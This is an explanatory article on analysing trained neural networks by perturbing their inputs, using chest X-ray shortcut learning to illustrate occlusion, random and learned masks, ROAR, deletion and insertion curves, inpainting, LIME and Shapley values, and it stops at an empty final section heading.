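# Post-hoc analysis of trained neural networks by changing their inputs: methods, costs and the difficulty of repair

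## What post-hoc analysis by input changes is, and what it offers

Post-hoc analysis is the study of a neural network after training, without changing the network. In one common form, the analyst deliberately changes an input, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The change to the input is called a perturbation, and could be hiding a patch of an image or swapping one name for another in a job application. Over many inputs, the differences in output show which features drive the network's decisions. People mostly use the method to look for faults, especially cases where a network gets the right answers for a bad reason.

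A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and then it stops. What remains is a fixed function. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, write it as f: X → Y, a mapping from the possible inputs X to the possible outputs Y. For a network that classifies radiographs, x is a grid of pixel brightnesses and f(x) might be a single number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of pneumonia. The same image always yields the same number. (Many language models pick their words partly at random, so there the fixed thing is the set of probabilities from which the words come.)

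A trained network's function is fixed, but that does not make it readable. Even a modest image network of 2018 had nearly seven million weights, and no single weight represents "pneumonia". This is why such networks are called "black boxes", though Ivanovs and colleagues concede that "grey box" would be more accurate, since engineers know the general principles on which they built them. The term "black-box access" is narrower and means being able to send inputs and read outputs, but not to see weights or internal activity. Analysis by input changes needs only this access.

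### The hospital tag

The best-known fault of this kind was found in a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the network on pooled images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new images from the same two places, it reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) On images from Indiana, which were not used in training, the AUC fell to 0.815.

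Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the other, the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH about four in five of those without it, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network can use this difference only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One of the features it used was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

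Retellings tend to give the token all the credit, which is too much. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would have left plenty of other clues. The evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital at all is also indirect, though it is good evidence. With training data in which both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia coming from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 at the familiar hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. (The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough.)

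Suppose that an engineer receives a trained pneumonia classifier that responds to a hospital's tag in the corner of the image and hardly at all to the lungs, and that nobody has told her this. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from nearly the same situation, with knee arthritis as the disease.

The tag is a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Deciding what counts as a proper connection requires knowledge of the subject and can be difficult. A chest drain, for example, is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so it has an obvious medical link with the condition. But a network that finds collapsed lungs by finding drains may miss patients who have not yet been treated, as Zech and colleagues pointed out, and those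 are the patients who need the diagnosis.

Whenever the tag appears, it shifts the output towards "pneumonia". This is a **bias**, meaning a systematic shift in outputs caused by an input feature. A bias in this sense may or may not be unfair or harmful.

Ordinary testing will not expose the fault, because developers usually test on a random share of their data that they held back from training, and in those images the tag still goes with the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location.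 A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have fitted the original data just as well, so no test on similar data could have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

A **shifted test set**, meaning test data in which the shortcut no longer goes with the right answer, can distinguish a network that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't. If the shortcut is a tag on radiographs, the test set could be the same radiographs with tags added at random. Images from a new hospital may also work, but only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in outside data as in data from the sources they were trained on. A COVID-19 classifier that relies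 on such features may therefore keep its score at a new hospital even though it bases its predictions on the wrong evidence.

**Worst-group accuracy** is a second way to find failures that a high average can hide. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group the data by both the correct label and the suspect feature, then measure accuracy in the group where the network does worst. For example, in a set of 1,000 radiographs, 450 might have both a tag and pneumonia, 450 neither, 50 pneumonia but no tag, and 50 a tag but no pneumonia. A classifier that uses only the tag would score 90% on average and zero in each of the two small groups. Real gaps are smaller but can still be large. On photographs of birds that the researchers had pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a standard network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0%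 in its worst group.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open problem in medical image classification. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text. They chose the word "signs" deliberately, because when they looked more closely at five images, three of those labelled as having no drain had one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings and scanner manufacturer among the known shortcuts, along with cues in medical images that people cannot readily see.

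### The working loop

The engineer with the suspect classifier would go about it roughly like this:

1. Choose a change. She pastes the tag into images that lack it, or erases it from images that have it.
2. Query the network with the original image x and the altered image x′.
3. Compare the outputs, either as a difference, f(x′) − f(x), or by asking whether the decision flips.
4. Summarise over many images: the average difference, or the share of decisions that flip.
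5. Form a claim about the cause, for instance that the tag raises the predicted probability of pneumonia whatever the lungs look like.
6. Attempt a repair, by further training or by editing the network's internals.
7. Test again, preferably with images and changes that the repair did not use.

Adebayo and colleagues turn the first four steps into a single number, the spurious score. They take images without the tag that the network does not assign to the class that goes with the tag, call it class j, and add the tag. The score is the share that now lands in class j:

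score = P( f(x with tag) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

They counted a network as dependent on the tag if it scored above 0.85 and as free of it if it scored below 0.1. These thresholds suited their purpose because they had contaminated the training data themselves and wanted clear cases of each kind. A network from outside such an experiment could easily score 0.4, which is between the two thresholds.

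When an edit flips a prediction, the edited feature is not always the reason, because almost any edit disturbs an image a little. DeGrave and colleagues controlled for this in their study of COVID-19 classifiers. Heat maps had highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show radiologists which side of the body is which. The researchers swapped these markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, and also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more than swapping the random patches. Without that comparison, the result would have shown only that the networks were sensitive to replacing parts of an image.

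Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used altered inputs to find a fault in existing networks, then to train a new network and test whether it had the same fault. Their tool adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and tries to keep the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. They made six altered versions of each of a set of scans with no reported findings, and ran them all through four existing networks. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Even in Ark+, the network with the weakest effect, an added lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers then trained their own network on real and altered scans together. It discriminated better on new data from the source of its real training scans, and on five of six diseases in outside data. When they repeated the edits, most of the false associations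 were gone, but a smaller one had appeared in the opposite direction. The network now tended to underrate a disease when another was present, probably because each altered scan in its training had been given only one disease.

Other groups run similar loops with other tools. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews and extends one of these, Reveal2Revise, which reveals a bias, models it, revises the network and evaluates it again. Much of the early work uses the network's internal activity, so it requires more than black-box access.

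### What the method offers

The first advantage is that testing a network on altered images does not change its weights, so the analysis cannot make the network any worse. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language networks, treats this as a guarantee and notes its value in legal proceedings, where the question may be why a particular system made a harmful mistake. The guarantee no longer holds once somebody tries to repair the network, and the diagnosis does not itself provide a repair.

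The method also works on any architecture. Ivanovs and colleagues stress that it does not use a network's internal design, so the same altered inputs can be given to different systems. Cooke and colleagues tested two conventional multi-disease classifiers and two foundation models (large general-purpose networks) this way, and could compare the results directly. The choice of edit depends on the data, since one can blur a photograph but not a sentence.

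Outsiders, such as a regulator or a hospital thinking of buying a classifier, can do this analysis without the developer giving them the model's weights. They need suitable inputs and permission to send enough of them, and the effort varies greatly from question to question.

The most important advantage of changing inputs is that it gives interventional evidence, the kind an experiment gives. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. The network may have relied on the drains, but patients with drains may also differ from the others in many ways, and perhaps their lungs had collapsed more visibly. If the analyst instead removes the drain from the same image, the patient stays constant and only the drain varies. The result supports a causal claim about the input-output function,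 that on these inputs, this change moves the output by this much.

Pasting a tag onto a radiograph doesn't affect the patient's health, so the result is evidence only about the network, not about the causes of pneumonia. The result is also less reliable if the edit changes more than intended. When Cooke and colleagues asked their tool for a disease other than an enlarged heart, at least 35% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, so part of the rise in predictions of enlarged hearts was correct.

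The method also reveals little about how a network works. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which answers the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?" Input changes can show that the tag matters without showing how the network detects it.

### Other routes to understanding a network

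Mark Xu's essay *Transparency Trichotomy* describes three ways to understand a network, a division he credits to Evan Hubinger. Inspection means studying the trained network directly, in practice by looking at its weights. Transparency via training rewards the network for being understandable while it learns. Transparency via architecture starts from a design that people can follow, such as a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions). Xu compares the three on scalability (how well the approach carries over to bigger networks and more data), gameability (how much less useful a tool becomes when something optimises against it) and quality (how much understanding it gives, and of what kind).

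Analysis by input changes is most similar to inspection, because both study a network that is already trained, but the two scale differently. In one of Xu's examples of inspection, researchers looked through the first layer of an image network and judged 28 of its 64 features to be filters of a familiar type. This takes skilled human work, and larger networks need more of it. With input changes, each query takes more compute on a larger network, but the human work depends mainly on how many suspicions there are to check. Xu thinks training for transparency should also scale well, but the measure of transparency has to be simple enough to train on, so it probably gives only weak understanding. He knew of no transparent architecture that could compete with black-box networks. A decision tree, for example, is easy to read with five variables but impossible to read with five million.

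Developers can game tests that rely on input changes. A developer who knows that the examiner will paste in hospital tags can train the network to ignore them, and the network may still identify the hospital from the rest of the picture, as Zech and colleagues' network could. The method gives clear answers about the features somebody thought to change and very little information about the rest. A commenter on Xu's essay objected that all three of his routes share a deeper problem, which is that nobody can yet say what kind of understanding would be enough to rule out bad behaviour. That seems right, and input changes do not solve this problem either, but an engineer can use them to test whether the tag changes the diagnosis without having a theory of understanding.

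## Hiding parts of an input and measuring the change

One way to find out which part of an image drives a network's output is occlusion, which means covering each part in turn and measuring how far the output falls. Ivanovs and colleagues trace research on changing inputs back to its first use on modern image networks, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier responded to the object in a photograph or just to its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball".

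For the chest X-ray classifier, the engineer first runs the network on the untouched image and notes the output, say 0.92 for pneumonia. She then chooses a patch size and a **baseline**, which replaces the removed part of the image, such as grey pixels. She places the patch in the top left corner, runs the network again, moves the patch a few pixels along, and repeats this until she has covered the whole image. Each region's score is the drop in output when the patch covers it. If the output is 0.35 with the patch over the hospital tag, that region scores 0.57. If it is 0.90 with the patch over the left lung, that region scores 0.02. Each score is called an **attribution**, and the scores for all the positions make up a heat map.

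Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, give a general formula for any region R and any baseline image b. In slightly simpler notation it is:

score(R) = f(x) − f( x·(1 − m) + b·m )

The mask m is 1 inside the region R and 0 outside it, so the network receives the baseline inside R and the original image everywhere else. A score can also be negative, as when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the back bumper of a truck and the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

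The same subtraction works for text. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, use one notation for both, in which an image is a list of patches and a text is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words):

score(word i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Words are harder than image patches to remove without side effects. Suppose a classifier of radiology reports gives "no sign of pneumonia" an output of 0.05, and deleting "no" raises it to 0.90. The score of −0.85 correctly measures the change in output, but the deletion reversed the sentence's meaning as well as removing evidence. Deletion also shifts every later word forward. Replacing the word with a blank token avoids the shift but still leaves the sentence incomplete.

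### Random masks and learned masks

A sliding patch has one fixed size and hides one place at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once, at random. Each of their masks starts as a 7-by-7 grid in which every cell is visible or hidden with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, so that the hidden areas go dark. It then runs the network on the result. After N masks, the importance of a pixel p is a weighted average:

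S(p) ≈ [ f(x·M₁)·M₁(p) + … + f(x·M_N)·M_N(p) ] / ( N · E[M] )

Here M₁(p) is 1 if the first mask leaves pixel p visible, 0 if the mask hides it, and in between at the mask's soft edges. E[M] is the average value of a mask, one half. The pixels of the tag get a high score if the network's output is high for most of the masks that leave the tag visible.

*RISE* used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, and needed only black-box access. One network detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. *RISE*'s map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data had contained few black sheep.

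*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets S(p) as the network's average output over all the masks that leave p visible, if one ignores the soft edges. A pixel that makes no difference therefore scores the average output over all masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels' scores on the same map are meaningful.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single best mask instead of averaging over thousands. Their mask has a value m for each pixel, from 1 (leave it alone) to 0 (replace it completely), and the search looks for the mask that makes this sum as small as possible:

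λ · (total of 1 − m over all pixels) + f(x altered by m)

The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes, and the second is the output that remains. The number λ sets the price of removing area. If it is very high, the best mask removes nothing, and if it is very low, the mask can cover far more than it needs to. In between, the result is a small region whose removal destroys the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. They also describe a preservation game, which looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the output high:

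λ · (total of m over all pixels) − f(x altered by m)

The method solves either game in about 300 small steps. At each step, it calculates which small changes to the mask would lower the sum fastest. This calculation runs backwards through the network's internals, so the method needs more than black-box access.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks exposed a likely shortcut. For an image in the class "chocolate sauce", the mask removed a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they covered each object by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They also checked some of the training images for that class, and spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

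λ is awkward to choose because no particular value is the right one. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) does without it. The analyst fixes the area of the mask, finds the mask of that area that gives the highest output, and then looks for the smallest area at which the output still reaches a chosen level.

### When one clue can stand in for another

Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 ("ill") if an X-ray has either a hospital tag or a scanner border, and 0 otherwise. Compare it with another that needs both. The outputs are:

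| What is visible | Either is enough | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and border | 1 | 1 |
| Tag only | 1 | 0 |
| Border only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The engineer takes an image with both a tag and a border and hides one at a time. The either-or classifier's output doesn't change, because the remaining feature is enough to produce it. Both features score zero, even though together they completely determine the output. She could easily conclude that the network ignores them.

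For the classifier that needs both the tag and the border, hiding either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the original output was only 1. The map looks as if the tag and the border were independent causes, but neither has any effect without the other.

The either-or problem occurs in real networks. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from. There were clues all over the image, so hiding one region would probably have changed the network's output very little.

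Hiding two regions at a time would solve the toy case, but not a case with three interchangeable clues. An image divided into just 49 regions has about 563 trillion combinations of regions. Shapley values, a scoring rule from game theory, can in principle handle interchangeable clues by averaging over all these combinations.

Random masks do better than a sliding patch here, because they often hide both features at once. Suppose that the masks hide the tag and the border independently, each half of the time. The either-or classifier's average output is 1 when the tag is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant piece of lung is visible. For the classifier that needs both features, the averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The tag stands out by 0.25 in both cases, so the contrast on the map can't be used to tell which rule the classifier follows.

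An analyst can tell the two rules apart by learning masks for both the deletion game and the preservation game. For the either-or classifier, the deletion mask has to remove both features, while the preservation mask keeps only the smaller one. For the classifier that needs both features, the deletion mask removes only the smaller one and the preservation mask keeps both. With a strict either-or rule, the search can't start from the untouched image, because no small change to the mask affects the output and so there is no gradient to follow. Fong and Vedaldi start with a circular mask in the centre of the image, large enough to remove almost all of the score.

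### The choice of baseline and patch size

Every baseline carries some information. On a chest X-ray, air is black and dense tissue is white, so a black patch over a lung may look like trapped air and a white one may look like disease. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur as baselines. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of the sliding square that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

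Different baselines mislead in different ways. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. Blur avoids the sharp edge, but a good classifier can often still recognise the object from the surroundings and the remaining smudge if the blurred region is small. The region then scores low even though the network uses it.

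Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show in *Inpainting Insights* that switching between simple fills may help little. They used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an image. They tried eight fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the average colour of the region and the average colour of its neighbours. The band-aid was not the most important region in any of the eight resulting maps. They explain that a fill may be so close to the original colour that hardly anything changes, or the outline of the filled region may still show what was there.

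The size of the patch also affects the scores. The sliding square that Petsiuk and colleagues ran for comparison was 64 by 64 pixels on images of 224 by 224, or about 8% of the picture. A small hospital tag would share its score with everything else under such a square. A patch much smaller than the tag would leave most of it readable, so every position would score close to zero. Smaller patches also take longer, and Stefani and colleagues note that going pixel by pixel can take hours for one image.

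### Images unlike anything in training

A radiograph with a grey square on it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike any image in the network's training data. If the output changes, the square may have hidden evidence that the network was using, or the network may behave erratically on unfamiliar images. The subtraction in the occlusion formula cannot distinguish between these two causes.

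In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found images for which the prediction changed when they deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels, even though most of the content was still easy to see. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that black or single-colour patches in microscope images of stained tissue look unlike any real tissue and distort the scores.

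Learned masks are especially prone to this, because the search can accept any mask that lowers the output. In Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, one mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that was supposed to remove a pole added sharp artificial marks to the sky. They reduced the problem by making the masks smooth and coarse and by shifting them slightly at random during the search, so that no mask could depend on a precise pattern of pixels.

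Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose when altered images look unfamiliar to it. They took a network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network probably lost accuracy mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

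ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test for heat maps. The heat-map method being tested ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. Researchers then replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, train new networks on the altered images and measure their accuracy. If the ranking is good, the replaced pixels held the information the networks need, so accuracy should drop steeply. ROAR's developers tested 18 ways of making heat maps on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each altered version of the data.

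After retraining, the three basic methods tested did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. All three use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Without retraining, they had appeared to work. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. These results show that a fall in accuracy without retraining is poor evidence that a heat map is accurate. They are not direct evidence against occlusion, because none of the 18 methods tested was an occlusion map.

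ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained network is a different one and can learn from clues that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This is the either-or problem again. If a map correctly picks out the tag, the new network can learn to use the border instead, and the map then scores poorly.

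Song, Cha and Seo (2023) make a more damaging criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they have since extended. They blurred finished heat maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

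The likely reason is the shape of the holes. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a network to choose which pixels to remove. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered holes are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large block is. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the holes may account for part of those two methods' success.

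### Deletion and insertion curves

Retraining is also too slow for everyday use. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two faster tests that keep the original network. In the deletion test, the analyst removes pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of the image removed. If the importance map is good, the curve falls early, so a small area under the curve is better. In the insertion test, the analyst starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The curve should rise early, so a large area is better.

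On ImageNet with one common network, the sliding square had a deletion score of 0.142 and an insertion score of 0.662. The random masks of *RISE* did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. However, *RISE* makes its maps by darkening parts of an image, and the deletion test also blacks out pixels, so a map that partly reflects the network's reaction to black areas could score better on that test.

The insertion and deletion tests measure different things. For the either-or classifier, a map that ranks the tag first, the lungs second and the border last does very well on the insertion test, because restoring the tag alone brings the output to 1. The same map does very badly on the deletion test, because the output stays at 1 until the border is removed at the very end. Guo and colleagues put ten such measures into a common notation and note that different measures often give conflicting results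 for the same explanation.

Both curves also have the weakness that prompted ROAR. Most of the images used to compute them have large missing or blurred areas, and the network has never trained on anything like them.

### Filling the gap with realistic content

The newer remedy is inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with realistic content. If it works, the altered X-ray shows ordinary background where the tag was, with nothing strange to affect the classifier's output. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for inpainting in wildlife research on the grounds that plain masks produce images too unrealistic to be of much use where plausibility is critical.

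Lindl and colleagues tested whether inpainting improves the maps themselves. They measured realism with a standard distance between the statistics of real and altered images, where lower is better. The distance was 30.5 when the hidden parts were filled with a plain average colour, 6.7 with a modern inpainting network and 56.5 with an older one, so inpainting is not always more realistic than plain colour.

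The maps improved much less than the images did. With the modern inpainting network, the method ranked the band-aid first, but over 100 images the average quality score moved only from −1.63 to −1.82 (lower is better). That score depends on how well the classifier recognises a tight crop around the highlighted area, which is only a rough proxy for what the network uses. Results varied slightly more between repeated runs than before, and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

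Inpainting can also undo the removal. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, the inpainting network painted them back in from a thin rim of red left at the edges. Widening the mask by eight pixels fixed this in that image. The problem could be subtler in medical images, where an inpainting network trained on one hospital's X-rays might well put the hospital tag back because its training images always had a tag in that corner.

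Cohen and colleagues use inpainting to grade maps from other methods. They have an image generator repaint a map's highest-ranked regions to look like the classifier's second choice. If the classifier's first choice is "cat" and its second is "dog", the generator paints something dog-like into those regions. The map gets credit only if the prediction changes to "dog", so a switch to an unrelated class no longer counts.

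Cohen and colleagues then measured how well each test separated real heat maps from random ones, with higher scores meaning better separation. On three convolutional networks, an older design, their test scored 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69, compared with 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32 for the best plain fill. On a vision transformer, a newer design, their test had no clear advantage. They take this as a sign that the transformer is less sensitive to unfamiliar images.

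Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between maps when their test and an older one disagreed, and the participants strongly preferred the maps that the new test ranked higher. This is evidence of **plausibility**, how well an explanation matches what a person expects the network to use. It is weaker evidence of **faithfulness**, how well the explanation matches what the network actually uses. They conclude that the two go together, but the two can differ when a network uses a shortcut. For example, most people would prefer a heat map that highlights the lungs to one that highlights a hospital tag, even for a classifier that uses the tag.

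The test also works only for things the generator can generate recognisably. For two of the networks, these were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The inpainting network in *Inpainting Insights* was trained on photographs of places and celebrities, so for chest X-rays the engineer would need one trained on X-rays, and she would have to check what else it changed.

Repeating the analysis with several baselines is a precaution that takes less work. Fong and Vedaldi did this for masks that they had learned using blur. They simplified the masks, applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour in turn, and found that the scores fell quickly with all three. If the hospital tag stands out whether the engineer covers it with grey, noise or blur, the result is probably not a quirk of one fill. She should also cover random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did,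 and try hiding the tag and the border together.

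## Fitting a simple model to many altered copies

Another way to use altered copies of an input is to fit a short formula to the network's outputs on all of them at once. The formula has one number for each part of the input, and the analyst reads those numbers because the network is unreadable. The best-known such method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

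### How LIME works

Suppose that the engineer wants to know why the pneumonia classifier gave one radiograph an output of 0.92. With LIME, she would go through these steps:

1. Split the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. There might be 50. (In a text, the parts are usually the words.)
2. Make an altered copy z by switching off a random selection of the parts. A superpixel that is off turns grey. A list z′ of 50 ones and zeros records which parts are still on.
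3. Run the network on the copy and note the output f(z).
4. Give the copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Repeat this for thousands of copies, then find the linear formula that best predicts the outputs from the lists.

The formula is a constant plus one coefficient for each part that is on:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w₅₀z′₅₀

LIME looks for the coefficients that make this quantity as small as possible:

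[ sum over all copies of π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² ] + Ω(g)

The first term is the formula's squared error, weighted so that close copies count most. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ), where D measures the distance from the original x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity and is infinite if the formula uses more than K parts, which keeps the formula short enough to read. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME first picks K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

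If the tag's coefficient is 0.4, the output among copies similar to this radiograph is about 0.4 higher when the tag is visible than when it is grey, with the other parts in the formula held fixed. The coefficient describes the network's behaviour around one image and may be quite different for the next patient.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its accuracy on held-out messages was 94%, but for one message, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a shortcut that also worked on the held-out messages, because they had the same headers.

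### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and a different σ can give different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, sought to remove this choice. They listed properties that the scores should have and showed that only one set of scores, the Shapley values, has them all. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the parts of the input, and the winnings are the network's output.

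*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper, describes the rule in terms of orderings. Start with every part hidden and reveal the parts one at a time in some order. Note how much the output changes when part i appears, and average that change over all possible orders. As a formula:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

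M is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set S, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Lundberg and Lee call their three properties local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores plus the output for a fully hidden input add up to the network's actual output. Missingness means that a part absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a part contributes at least as much in a second network as in the first, whatever else is visible, its score in the second must not be lower. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

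With 50 parts there are far too many sets S to compute the formula directly. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, KernelSHAP, is the same regression as LIME's with no complexity penalty and with a different weight for a copy that has k visible parts:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. With ten parts, a copy with one part visible or one part hidden has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five visible has about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. The weight is infinite when all parts are hidden or all are visible, which forces the formula to be exactly right in those two cases. The coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the analyst used every possible copy, but they are estimates when the analyst uses a random sample. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one instance of a general recipe for fitting simple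 models to a network's outputs on random alterations.

### What the scores say about the either-or classifier

The either-or classifier outputs 1 if an X-ray has a hospital tag or a scanner border, so hiding one at a time when both were present gave each a score of zero. Shapley values correct this by averaging each feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features can be added. With two features, there are only two orders. If the tag is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If the border is added first, the output is already 1 and adding the tag changes nothing. The tag therefore scores one half, as does the border, and the two scores add up to the output.

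For the classifier that needs both features, the tag contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is also one half. The two classifiers have identical Shapley values, although erasing the tag changes this classifier's output from 1 to 0 and has no effect on the other's.

LIME's scores fall between those of simple hiding and Shapley values. Suppose that the copies are the four possible combinations, with a weight of 1 when both features are visible, 0.5 when one is hidden and 0.1 when both are. The tag then scores as follows:

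| Score for the tag | Either is enough | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tag alone | 0 | 1 |
| LIME with these weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The more weight LIME gives to copies close to the original, the more its results resemble those from hiding one part at a time. With equal weights, it gives 0.5 in both columns. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if she erases the tag needs the first row.

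### Where the methods break

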